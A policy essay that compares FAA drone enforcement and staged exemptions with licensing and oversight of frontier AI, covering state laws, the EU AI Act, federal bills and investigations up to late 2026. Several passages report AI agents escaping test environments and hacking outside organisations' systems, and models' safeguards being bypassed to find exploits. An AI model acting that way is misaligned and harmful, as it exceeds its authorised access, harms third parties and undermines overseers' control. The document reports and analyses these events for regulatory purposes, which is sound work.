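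Under DETER, the FAA sends the operator a notice listing the alleged violations and a reduced fine or suspension. An operator who accepts has ten days from the date of issue to sign the notice, pay the fine or surrender the certificate, and complete any required corrective action. The operator also gives up the right to appeal and has a finding of violation placed on their record. Only individuals accused of a first drone violation can take part, and only once. The FAA excludes cases involving alcohol, drugs, weapons, unrelated crimes or particularly egregious conduct.

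The FAA chooses where and when to offer these settlements, and it planned to use them around the football World Cup in June and July 2026. AAAE's *FAA Establishes New Policy Aimed at Increasing Enforcement Actions* (2026), written for airport executives, argues that the FAA needed a simpler process because it has few staff to police a great many drone flights.

In AOPA's *To DETER, or not to DETER* (2026), Ian Arendt, a lawyer with the pilots' association, asks how the FAA will ensure fairness if it skips the review it had just called necessary. He also doubts that the penalties are "significantly reduced" and objects that operators must make a permanent choice within ten days on limited information.

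An operator can decline and have the ordinary process instead, which answers part of the complaint. But the FAA need not list every violation in the notice, and it warns that it may allege more if the operator declines. The policy contains no scale of penalties, so a first-time violator cannot tell how good the offer is. Somebody who made an honest mistake and can't afford a lawyer may well sign even if the FAA's evidence is poor. Publishing the usual penalty beside the reduced one would fix much of this with little effort.

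The FAA has also been unclear about which cases qualify. When the FAA (2026) announced the programme, it said unauthorised flights in restricted airspace were not eligible, but the only temporary restrictions the formal policy excludes by name are those that protect the president and other officials. The most likely offence at a World Cup match is flying into the temporary restriction around the stadium, so this difference could determine whether DETER applies to most of the pilots caught there.

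### Who gets caught

DroneXL claims that every pilot who was fined lacked a Part 107 certificate and had not registered the drone. FAA documents support the certificate claim better than the registration claim. The agency's February 2026 announcement does not give the certificate or registration status of the people fined. Its 2024 announcement describes six of the 27 people fined, none of whom had a remote pilot certificate. Two had not registered their drones and a third had registered improperly, but the FAA mentions no registration fault for the other three. DroneXL gives details for only four of the 18 fines announced in 2026.

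The pattern on certificates may also partly reflect the available penalties. Fines are the FAA's only penalty for operators without a certificate, but it can suspend the certificates of those who have one, and in 2025 it took action against eight certificates. A count of fines alone would make certified pilots look more compliant than they are. According to DroneXL, one of the pilots had flown an unregistered drone near Mar-a-Lago, the president's Florida home, so passing the test does not guarantee that a pilot will register a drone.

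Location affects who appears in the enforcement figures at least as much. Of the six people the FAA described in 2024, four had flown at or near major sporting events and the other two close to helicopters. Police or other officials were probably present in most of these cases. Someone who flies just as carelessly over a quiet suburb is much less likely to be counted.

Some operators reveal their own violations. Inspectors told GAO that they used YouTube and Facebook videos as evidence, and DiCiurcio had published his own. Registered operators also reported competitors who were not following Part 107. A smuggler is harder to find if he posts no videos and has no competitors willing to call the FAA.

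### Deterrence without a denominator

Judging whether fines deter violations requires knowing how many violations occur. The FAA does not know that number, and it has no count of flights. The number of fines could fall because pilots were behaving better or because inspectors were busy with other work.

The FAA proposed about 15 fines a year between October 2022 and June 2024, if the 27 it announced were all of them. Suppose each of the country's estimated 1.69 million recreational drones had a different owner and one owner in a hundred broke a serious rule each year. Fewer than one violator in a thousand would then have received a fine, and averaged over all violators, the fines would have come to about $12 each. If only one owner in a thousand broke a serious rule, the average would have been about $115. No data supports either violation rate, but at both rates the small chance of getting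 caught matters much more than the $75,000 maximum fine. That is a good argument for a programme like DETER that could reach more people.

The 2026 World Cup gave an idea of what more intensive policing finds. Scripps News' *Drone crackdown* (2026) reports that the authorities had seized more than 500 drones by 2 July, about three weeks into the tournament. One man faced charges for flying too close to a match in Houston while trying to film a church. The FAA had announced its stricter policy months earlier, but hundreds of people still flew where the police thought they should not have. More might have flown without the policy, and some of those who flew had probably never heard of it.

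A fairer test would use the same detection equipment at similar events before and after a policy change, and count flights as well as seizures. GAO found in 2019 that the FAA had no plans to identify the data that would show whether its oversight was effective. The FAA agreed to identify that data. It proposed the Remote ID rule three months later and made legal action the default more than six years later.

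## Licensing and registration of frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Congress has never passed a default ban on AI like the one behind the FAA's drone cases. In early December 2026, neither US nor EU law required companies to get a licence before training or releasing a frontier model, although more and more laws required them to publish safety plans, file notices or report accidents.

### The 2023 proposals for a licence

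In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing as one way to enforce safety standards for frontier models. Blumenthal and Hawley, the subcommittee's leaders, published their framework for AI legislation that September.

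The framework was a short outline, not a bill. It covered companies building general-purpose models such as GPT-4 or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. An independent body would have had the power to audit applicants. The outline set no standard for how safe a model had to be, which is the hardest thing for a licensing body to decide.

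Congress did not turn the outline into law. The Senate leadership's AI plan of May 2024 focused on research spending and left most regulatory questions to committees. President Biden had issued an executive order that used an existing statute, the Defense Production Act, to require companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Industry support also faded. In May 2025, according to the Washington Post, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

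Inaction by Congress also affected AI and drones in opposite ways. Businesses that wanted to fly drones needed new rules, but an AI company can carry on as before if a bill fails. Supporters of an AI licence therefore have to secure a prohibition first, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

### California, New York and Illinois

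State legislatures moved faster and chose disclosure over licensing. Suppose a company has earned $2 billion a year for three years, spent $4 billion on AI development in that time, and is about to release a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including this company. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and then follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

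The company must also publish a report on the model no later than its release. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days and regularly send that office summaries of the risks from using its own models internally. The law also protects whistleblowers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

Neither the framework nor the model needs approval from California's government. A company could comply by publishing weak precautions and following them, although the public and its competitors could see how weak they were.

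New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same $500 million revenue threshold. It also requires a published framework, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the state has opened registration for large frontier developers. The register will show the state which companies the law covers. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

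Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. They will provide a kind of check that the FAA's drone exemptions lacked.

American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A $1 million fine would equal less than five hours of the example company's revenue, so the laws probably depend more on publicity and the risk of repeated violations than on any single fine.

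### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. GPT-4 exceeds the European threshold but not the American one.

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The example company might therefore have to notify the Commission before it finished training the model. It could argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission could reject the argument. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and it must publish a list of the models with systemic risk.

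Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. They must also keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, but they can release a model without waiting for the authorities to respond.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for the example company is $60 million, 60 times California's maximum for one violation.

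The Commission can also order a company to withdraw or recall a model, though this would achieve little once the weights were public.

The act is stricter about high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Their providers must complete a conformity assessment before putting them on the market. In most cases the provider does the assessment itself, so even these companies seldom have to wait for an official's approval.

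### Voluntary testing in Washington

The Trump administration chose voluntary cooperation. The president's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

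According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had likened an earlier version of the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. But the order's section on frontier models authorises no mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The administration finished the detailed framework by its August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September. Secrecy may be justified for the tests, since a detailed list of dangerous cyber skills could help attackers. There seems to be less reason to keep the procedure secret, and without it outsiders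 cannot tell what happens when a model does badly.

The government had already shown that it could stop a release without a licensing law. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls later that month.

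In practice, this was a power to block releases, though it came from an export law. This public case fits ARI's complaint that the administration was preventing releases on unspecified criteria, but a single example cannot show how often that happened.

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed an accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list signatories from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and set up a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it. According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. Robles (2026), in *White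 House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence" the same day and that the vice president said he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

The accord would bring outside auditors into these companies before Illinois requires them. A company that ignored it would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, but no fixed penalty.

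### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most detailed federal proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), in July 2026. It sorts developers into three tiers, and each higher tier includes the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
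| Large | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register |
| Very large | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a government-licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The example company has earned $6 billion over three years, enough for the top tier, but its $4 billion in development spending leaves it in the middle tier. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds, including the compute threshold, but not lower them. That would keep the department from gradually extending the law to small firms, but would be a problem if dangerous models became cheaper to train.

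The registration clause comes closest to a ban, because a large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it had a current disclosure statement on file and had paid a fee. The statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and its contact people, but doesn't describe the models. The bill gives the department no power to refuse a complete statement because a model looks dangerous. The clause resembles the rule that an owner must register an aircraft before flying it.

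The penalty for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is about 1 per cent of what even the smallest company in the tier spends on AI development in an average year. The attorney general could also seek an injunction, which would matter much more.

The bill would license the verifiers who assess the largest developers, rather than the developers themselves. Each verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and had adequate methods. At least every six months, it would report to the department and the developer on whether the developer's precautions were good enough. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to fall short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This would give verifiers a reason to report problems, although developers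 would still choose and presumably pay them.

The standard verifiers would apply is loose. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. A verifier would have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small and disputed chance of a disaster, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree. Europe's drone assessment, by contrast, has a numerical target for deaths per flight hour.

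Under the bill, a developer could reject a verifier's advice and keep its model on the market, though the department's later rules might make some corrections compulsory. The bill penalises developers that fail to hire a verifier, refuse it access or do not answer its reports. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of the model. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the limits on this power:

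- A provisional order lasts 45 days.
- A final order lasts 90 days and needs a fresh finding for each renewal.
- The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can go to court.
- Breaking an order costs up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations are crimes.

For the example company, $10 million is nearly twice its daily revenue of about $5.5 million, so this penalty could change its decision.

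The emergency power would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might have prevented something like the June export controls, or at least forced the government to give written reasons and defend them. But officials could still describe a similar restriction as ordinary export policy, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason for it.

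In return, states could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The sponsors say they want to avoid a patchwork of state laws (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

### The June draft and its critics

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a longer discussion draft of 269 pages that the same sponsors released on 4 June and that also covered matters such as the workforce. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks, and that violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. For three years, the draft would also have overridden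 state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them.

That clause drew most of the criticism. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called overriding the states a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state legislation into a ceiling. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Industry and labour groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

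The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted stronger federal powers and a narrower override of state law. The July bill moved toward both by including emergency orders and listing the particular subjects that states could not regulate. But the sponsors' summary does not mention a three-year limit, so the narrower override might last longer.

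### Other bills in Congress

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated over a bill that would let the government block unsafe releases. According to Stan, the bill would also give developers a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks stalled in late September.

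Hawley and Blumenthal have replaced their 2023 licensing idea with a testing programme. Their bill, S. 2938, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems and evaluate risks such as loss of control. The text they introduced in September 2025 would bar anyone from deploying such a system without taking part in the programme and supplying the information the department requested, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. A poor test result would not by itself prevent release. Hawley told Roll Call (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026) that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to "firm it up".

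The shutdown bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security act after something had gone wrong, by ordering a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies. It would also require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". Roll Call reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking the switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. The department's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

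Lieu and Moran introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. A shutdown order would have helped only if officials had known about the intrusion while it was happening.

### After the elections

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, with no further action listed by early September. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the elections and said companies could "self-police". President Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax".

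Smith (2026) reports in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith expects this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would normally become its chair. She has called for independent testing and opposes overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Lieu has privately suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI.

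A licensing law would still be unlikely to pass. Trump remains president until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. House Democrats are also divided over the FRONTIER Act, which requires less of developers than a licence would. Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has cited Trahan's work as an example of his party's efforts, while others object to the act's effect on state laws.

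### What each instrument does

The table sorts the laws, proposals and voluntary schemes by five tools: registration, disclosure, audit, power to block, and prior approval. "Disclosure" includes reports to the government as well as to the public.

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Tools | Does a developer need approval first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Never became a licensing law | Registration, disclosure, audit, prior approval | Yes |
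| California SB 53 | In force | Disclosure | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Registration, disclosure | No, but it must register |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | Disclosure; audit from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | In force | Registration by notice, disclosure, power to block | No, but it must notify the Commission |
| June 2026 executive order | In force, voluntary | Disclosure to the government | No |
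| September 2026 accord | Signed, voluntary | Audit | No |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committees | Registration, disclosure, audit, power to block | No, but it must file a statement |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Disclosure, audit | No |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Talks stalled in September; no public text | Power to block | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 | Not passed | Disclosure, government testing | No, but it must take part in testing |
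| Lieu–Moran bill | Not passed | Power to block | No |

Only the 2023 framework would have created a default prohibition like the one on aircraft. The FRONTIER Act and S. 2938 would forbid some activity until a developer completed a step, but the developer could do so without persuading anyone that its model was safe.

The difference could shrink. If the Energy Department took months to test each model and a developer had to wait for the results, S. 2938 would work rather like a licence. A future Congress could also turn a filing requirement into an approval requirement by adding a safety standard and a power to refuse, since the office, the forms and the list of companies would already exist.

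### Investigations under existing law

Trump has argued that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is testing part of that claim. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026).

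Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Axios, October 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The FTC can act if a company misleads its customers about safety. The state disclosure laws may help it, because a published framework is a promise that investigators can compare with what the company did. But a deception case would be much harder to bring against a company that was honest about a dangerous model. The FTC would instead have to show that releasing the model was unfair to consumers, which is an awkward way to address a risk that falls mostly on people who never used the product.

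The European Commission has more direct powers. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. In the autumn, the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contained and tested their models.

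Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". An agent that breaks into a stranger's website has acted in the real world, but the companies could reply that they never meant to test it there and that the phrase refers to planned trials. If they are right, the Commission could still investigate the models they had already released, but its case over the break-ins would be much weaker.

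## What the drone sequence implies for staged AI licences

The FAA began with a default prohibition, exempted operators one at a time, then wrote a general rule for the flights it understood best and kept requiring individual permission for the rest. Staged licensing of frontier AI would follow much the same order. A developer would first receive a narrow permission, which the regulator would widen as evidence of safe operation accumulated and could narrow again if something went wrong.

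Granting exemptions before writing general rules suited the FAA because the law already prohibited uncertified flight, most applicants wanted to do similar things, the rules stayed useful for years, and accidents hurt few people at a time. Frontier AI differs on all four points, though not every difference counts against a licence.

### No prohibition to be exempt from

Film companies petitioned the FAA in 2014 because flying drones for pay without its permission was illegal. An AI developer has no comparable reason to apply for a licence. If licences were optional, a developer that expected a bad result could skip the review and release its model anyway.

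A licensing law would therefore have to start by prohibiting something. Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, made the case for doing so in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024). He was writing a few weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back, which Smith saw as evidence of the limits of self-regulation. He argues that some harms from advanced AI could be so severe that it may be better to regulate beforehand than to rely on rules, such as liability, that apply only afterwards. A company can't fully compensate people for a disaster that costs more than it owns.

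Smith thinks the government could require a licence for the hardware, the training and the release. In his example, Microsoft would need one for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the model to customers. He includes the earlier stages because a rival country could steal a model from a badly secured data centre before anyone released it.

Later events support him on this point. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. A licence that applied only at release would not have covered those tests.

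Licensing can also develop in the opposite direction from the drone sequence. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes how this happened with American drug regulation. In 1906 Congress gave the government power to inspect medicines already on sale and remove them. Review before sale began in the 1930s, after a regulatory crisis, and companies did not have to prove that drugs worked until 1962. Frontier AI regulation in 2026 is closer to drug regulation in 1906, since the EU can withdraw a model but developers do not need approval to release one.

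A new prohibition would also affect products that people already use, whereas the FAA had no lawful commercial drone industry to ground. Congress would probably have to let existing models stay in use for a time, as the FAA let exemption holders keep flying until their exemptions expired.

It is harder to decide what an applicant for an AI licence would have to prove. The FAA granted drone exemptions from existing aviation standards, and film companies could compare their drones with the helicopters they would replace. An AI regulator could ask whether a new model adds risk beyond that of models already on the market. But each approval would raise the baseline for the next, so the regulator could approve ten small increases in risk that add up to one it would have rejected.

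### Few developers, but possibly many applications

The FAA had approved more than 5,500 exemptions and had over 7,000 requests waiting when Part 107 came out. There are far fewer frontier developers. Only four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, took part in the pilot assessment behind the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

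Suppose ten companies each released three new models a year and needed a licence for each one. A regulator would receive 30 applications a year. If each model then had a new version every month, and every version needed its own approval, the regulator would receive 360. Requiring separate approval for each use of a model, such as tutoring or writing software, would add hundreds more.

Even 360 a year is about 30 a month, a tenth of the number the FAA approved in May 2015. But contractors could check most drone petitions against a list, because the flights resembled one another. An AI safety case takes much more work to review. If one review took five people three months, 30 applications a year would occupy about 38 full-time reviewers, and 360 would occupy 450.

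Biber and Ruhl favour specific permits for activities that could do great harm and that differ from one another. Frontier models meet both conditions, and having few developers makes such permits practical. The advantage of having few developers disappears if the law defines the licensed unit too finely.

Carpenter and Ezell show how hard that definition is to write. Drug regulators mainly regulate a molecule, which stays the same after approval. A developer or customer can change a model's behaviour by training it further or by building it into software that gives it tools. The regulator would have to decide which changes create a new model, and whether test results for one version still apply to the next.

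### Licensing the developer

One way to avoid this problem is to license the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour regulating large developers for similar reasons. METR reached a similar view from its pilot, and in a June progress report it called periodic assessment of a whole company "much more promising" for risks from misalignment than assessing one model when it goes public (METR, 2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. A company may use a model internally for months before release, so a review at release would come too late to catch problems from that period.

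Drone regulators have moved the same way for complex operations. Part 108 would make the operating company, rather than each pilot, responsible, and Europe's operator certificate lets an approved company authorise its own flights.

The objection is that a careful company can still release a dangerous model. Its record may be a poor guide to a new model with abilities that none of the earlier ones had. Carpenter and Ezell add that the companies that deploy a model may differ from the one that trained it, and may lack the information to test it properly. A licence could partly address this by covering the developer but listing the models it may release, much as airlines and their aircraft are certified separately. Adding a much more capable model to the list would need a review, while a minor update would not.

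### Rules in years, capabilities in months

The FAA took almost 56 months to replace night waivers with a general rule, while the hacking ability of AI models changed a great deal within eight months.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this ability on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to solve AISI's small, weakly defended range. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts, and a newer version did so in six. The newer version was the first model to solve a range that imitates an industrial control system.

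AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, covers a much harder range called Zero Energy. Its designers had reviewed the network's security and left no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, the fastest in about five hours. The median run cost $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

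These tests make the models look somewhat more dangerous than the public versions, because AISI switched off the safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The speed of change is still striking. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in the autumn, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In December the same model solved Zero Energy in every run it completed. The targets were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but a regulator that had relied on the earlier result would have had to reconsider within months.

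A rule that named a dangerous level of AI ability would go out of date quickly. Part 107 aged better because its limits concern weight, height and visibility, which matter in much the same way however good the drone is. AI rules might last longer if they set procedures, such as which tests a developer must run and what it must report, and left the ability levels to individual licences.

The FAA's summary grants showed that individual permission is easier to change than a general rule, but the agency moved faster by giving up most of its scrutiny. Smith suggests that speed may matter more than any other quality in an AI regulator.

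Good reviews, however, take much longer than developers take to widen access to a new model. On 5 November METR published a review of how far Anthropic's models, as they stood on 15 July, could automate research. The 113 days between those dates included the month that Anthropic spent finishing the document under review. OpenAI, by contrast, gave a limited set of organisations access to GPT-6 Astra on launch day and planned to include all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days".

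### What a mistake costs

The FAA could grant thousands of permissions with weak checks and still find out whether the rules were adequate without too much harm, because drone accidents are mostly local and the agency can ground a pilot afterwards.

The same approach could work for many AI failures. A company that offers a model only through an API can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June when export controls arrived. If the model has been giving bad tax advice, the harm stops and the company can compensate the customers. The company can no longer switch the model off once it publishes the weights. Cutting off API access would also come too late if the model had already helped someone design a weapon.

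A clean record is weak evidence against rare disasters. Suppose 30 similar models each ran for a year without causing a catastrophe. At 95 per cent confidence, that would rule out only a risk above about 10 per cent per model per year. Nobody would accept a risk close to that, so a regulator could not wait for experience to show whether the models are safe, as the FAA did with night flight.

Carpenter and Ezell think there is a more basic problem than small numbers. Drug regulators know where most of the danger lies, for instance in the liver, and have methods for estimating how often harm occurs. With frontier AI, people can list possible disasters but cannot estimate their probabilities, and the list may omit some of the worst. They compare this with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

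Drug regulation also offers a partial remedy. Regulators now approve many medicines based on surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for the outcome people care about, such as tumour growth instead of death. An AI regulator could similarly track warning signs, including unauthorised access to outside systems and successful attempts to get round safeguards.

Developers have far more of this information than the FAA ever had about drones. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three of its four break-ins. It found the fourth only in August, as a result of gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. But it might have missed the fourth case for longer if no outsider had been due to see the files.

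### Why drug-style approval fits poorly, and what could survive

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test a product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Other rules can require tests without giving anyone a veto. Combining required tests with a veto strongly affects behaviour, because a drug company that wants its next product approved has good reason to keep the regulator's trust.

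Their paper lists the conditions that make this work for medicines. The regulator can identify the product and the firm, knows when a trial is taking place, and has good methods for measuring risk. A company would struggle to sell a new medicine secretly, partly because insurers pay only for recognised products. The industry also has a manageable number of firms.

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others. Developers are reluctant to share information, and in 2024 their documentation was inconsistent. The US had more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while AI had no similar workforce. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data-centre owners could notice it, but better algorithms could bring training within reach of smaller groups. Developers could also move to countries with weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell consider the greatest obstacles to be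 the difficulty of enforcing the tests and restrictions and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk.

They do not rule out approval. They advise treating lighter rules as a source of lessons, and using incident reports and better tests to build the methods that approval would need. Some of the obstacles have already shrunk. New York has opened a register of large developers, and California requires them to report serious incidents. The law also created some of the conditions that help drug regulators, by requiring companies to register an experimental drug before testing it on people. A similar duty for AI would make tests visible too, but the regulator would still have to decide which results were safe enough.

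Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that if the first serious accident were catastrophic, regulators might have no chance to apply its lessons. This is why some people want strict rules from the start. But even strict regulators struggle to enforce conditions after approval. In a study they cite of drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research five years later. The FAA's record with its exemption holders was no better, and in both cases the agency had the legal power to require compliance.

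### Who benefits from a licence

Smith, who supports licensing, warns that complicated or overbroad requirements could entrench a handful of powerful companies. Biber and Ruhl also see individual permits in general as biased towards existing holders.

Carpenter and Ezell sharpen the worry by suggesting that approval regulation may depend partly on having few firms. A regulator can watch ten developers closely but not a thousand. If so, the concentrated market that critics fear licensing would preserve also helps make licensing practical.

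Large developers have taken mixed positions on licensing. Altman called for a licensing agency in 2023, but by 2025 he considered approval before release "disastrous". In 2026 a draft federal bill leaked from Anthropic. In the newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it tougher than the FRONTIER Act on some points and softer on others, and doubted that it was better than no law because it would have overridden so much state law. Nathan Calvin, a critic who campaigns on AI safety, objected that the bill would make it extremely hard for the government to block a company's systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better, but defended its record and pointed to its support for California's SB 53. Incumbents may therefore try to weaken a licence as readily as they use one against competitors.

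The design of a licence matters for small firms. When the FAA replaced the private pilot certificate with a $150 test for commercial drone operators, people who could not have afforded flying lessons could start a business. The simplest way to protect small AI developers is to set a licensing threshold that exempts them, but a small firm could one day train a dangerous model cheaply. A threshold based partly on tested ability would cover that firm, but someone would first have to test its model.

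### Staged permission in Utah and California

Two states already use staged permission for narrower kinds of AI.

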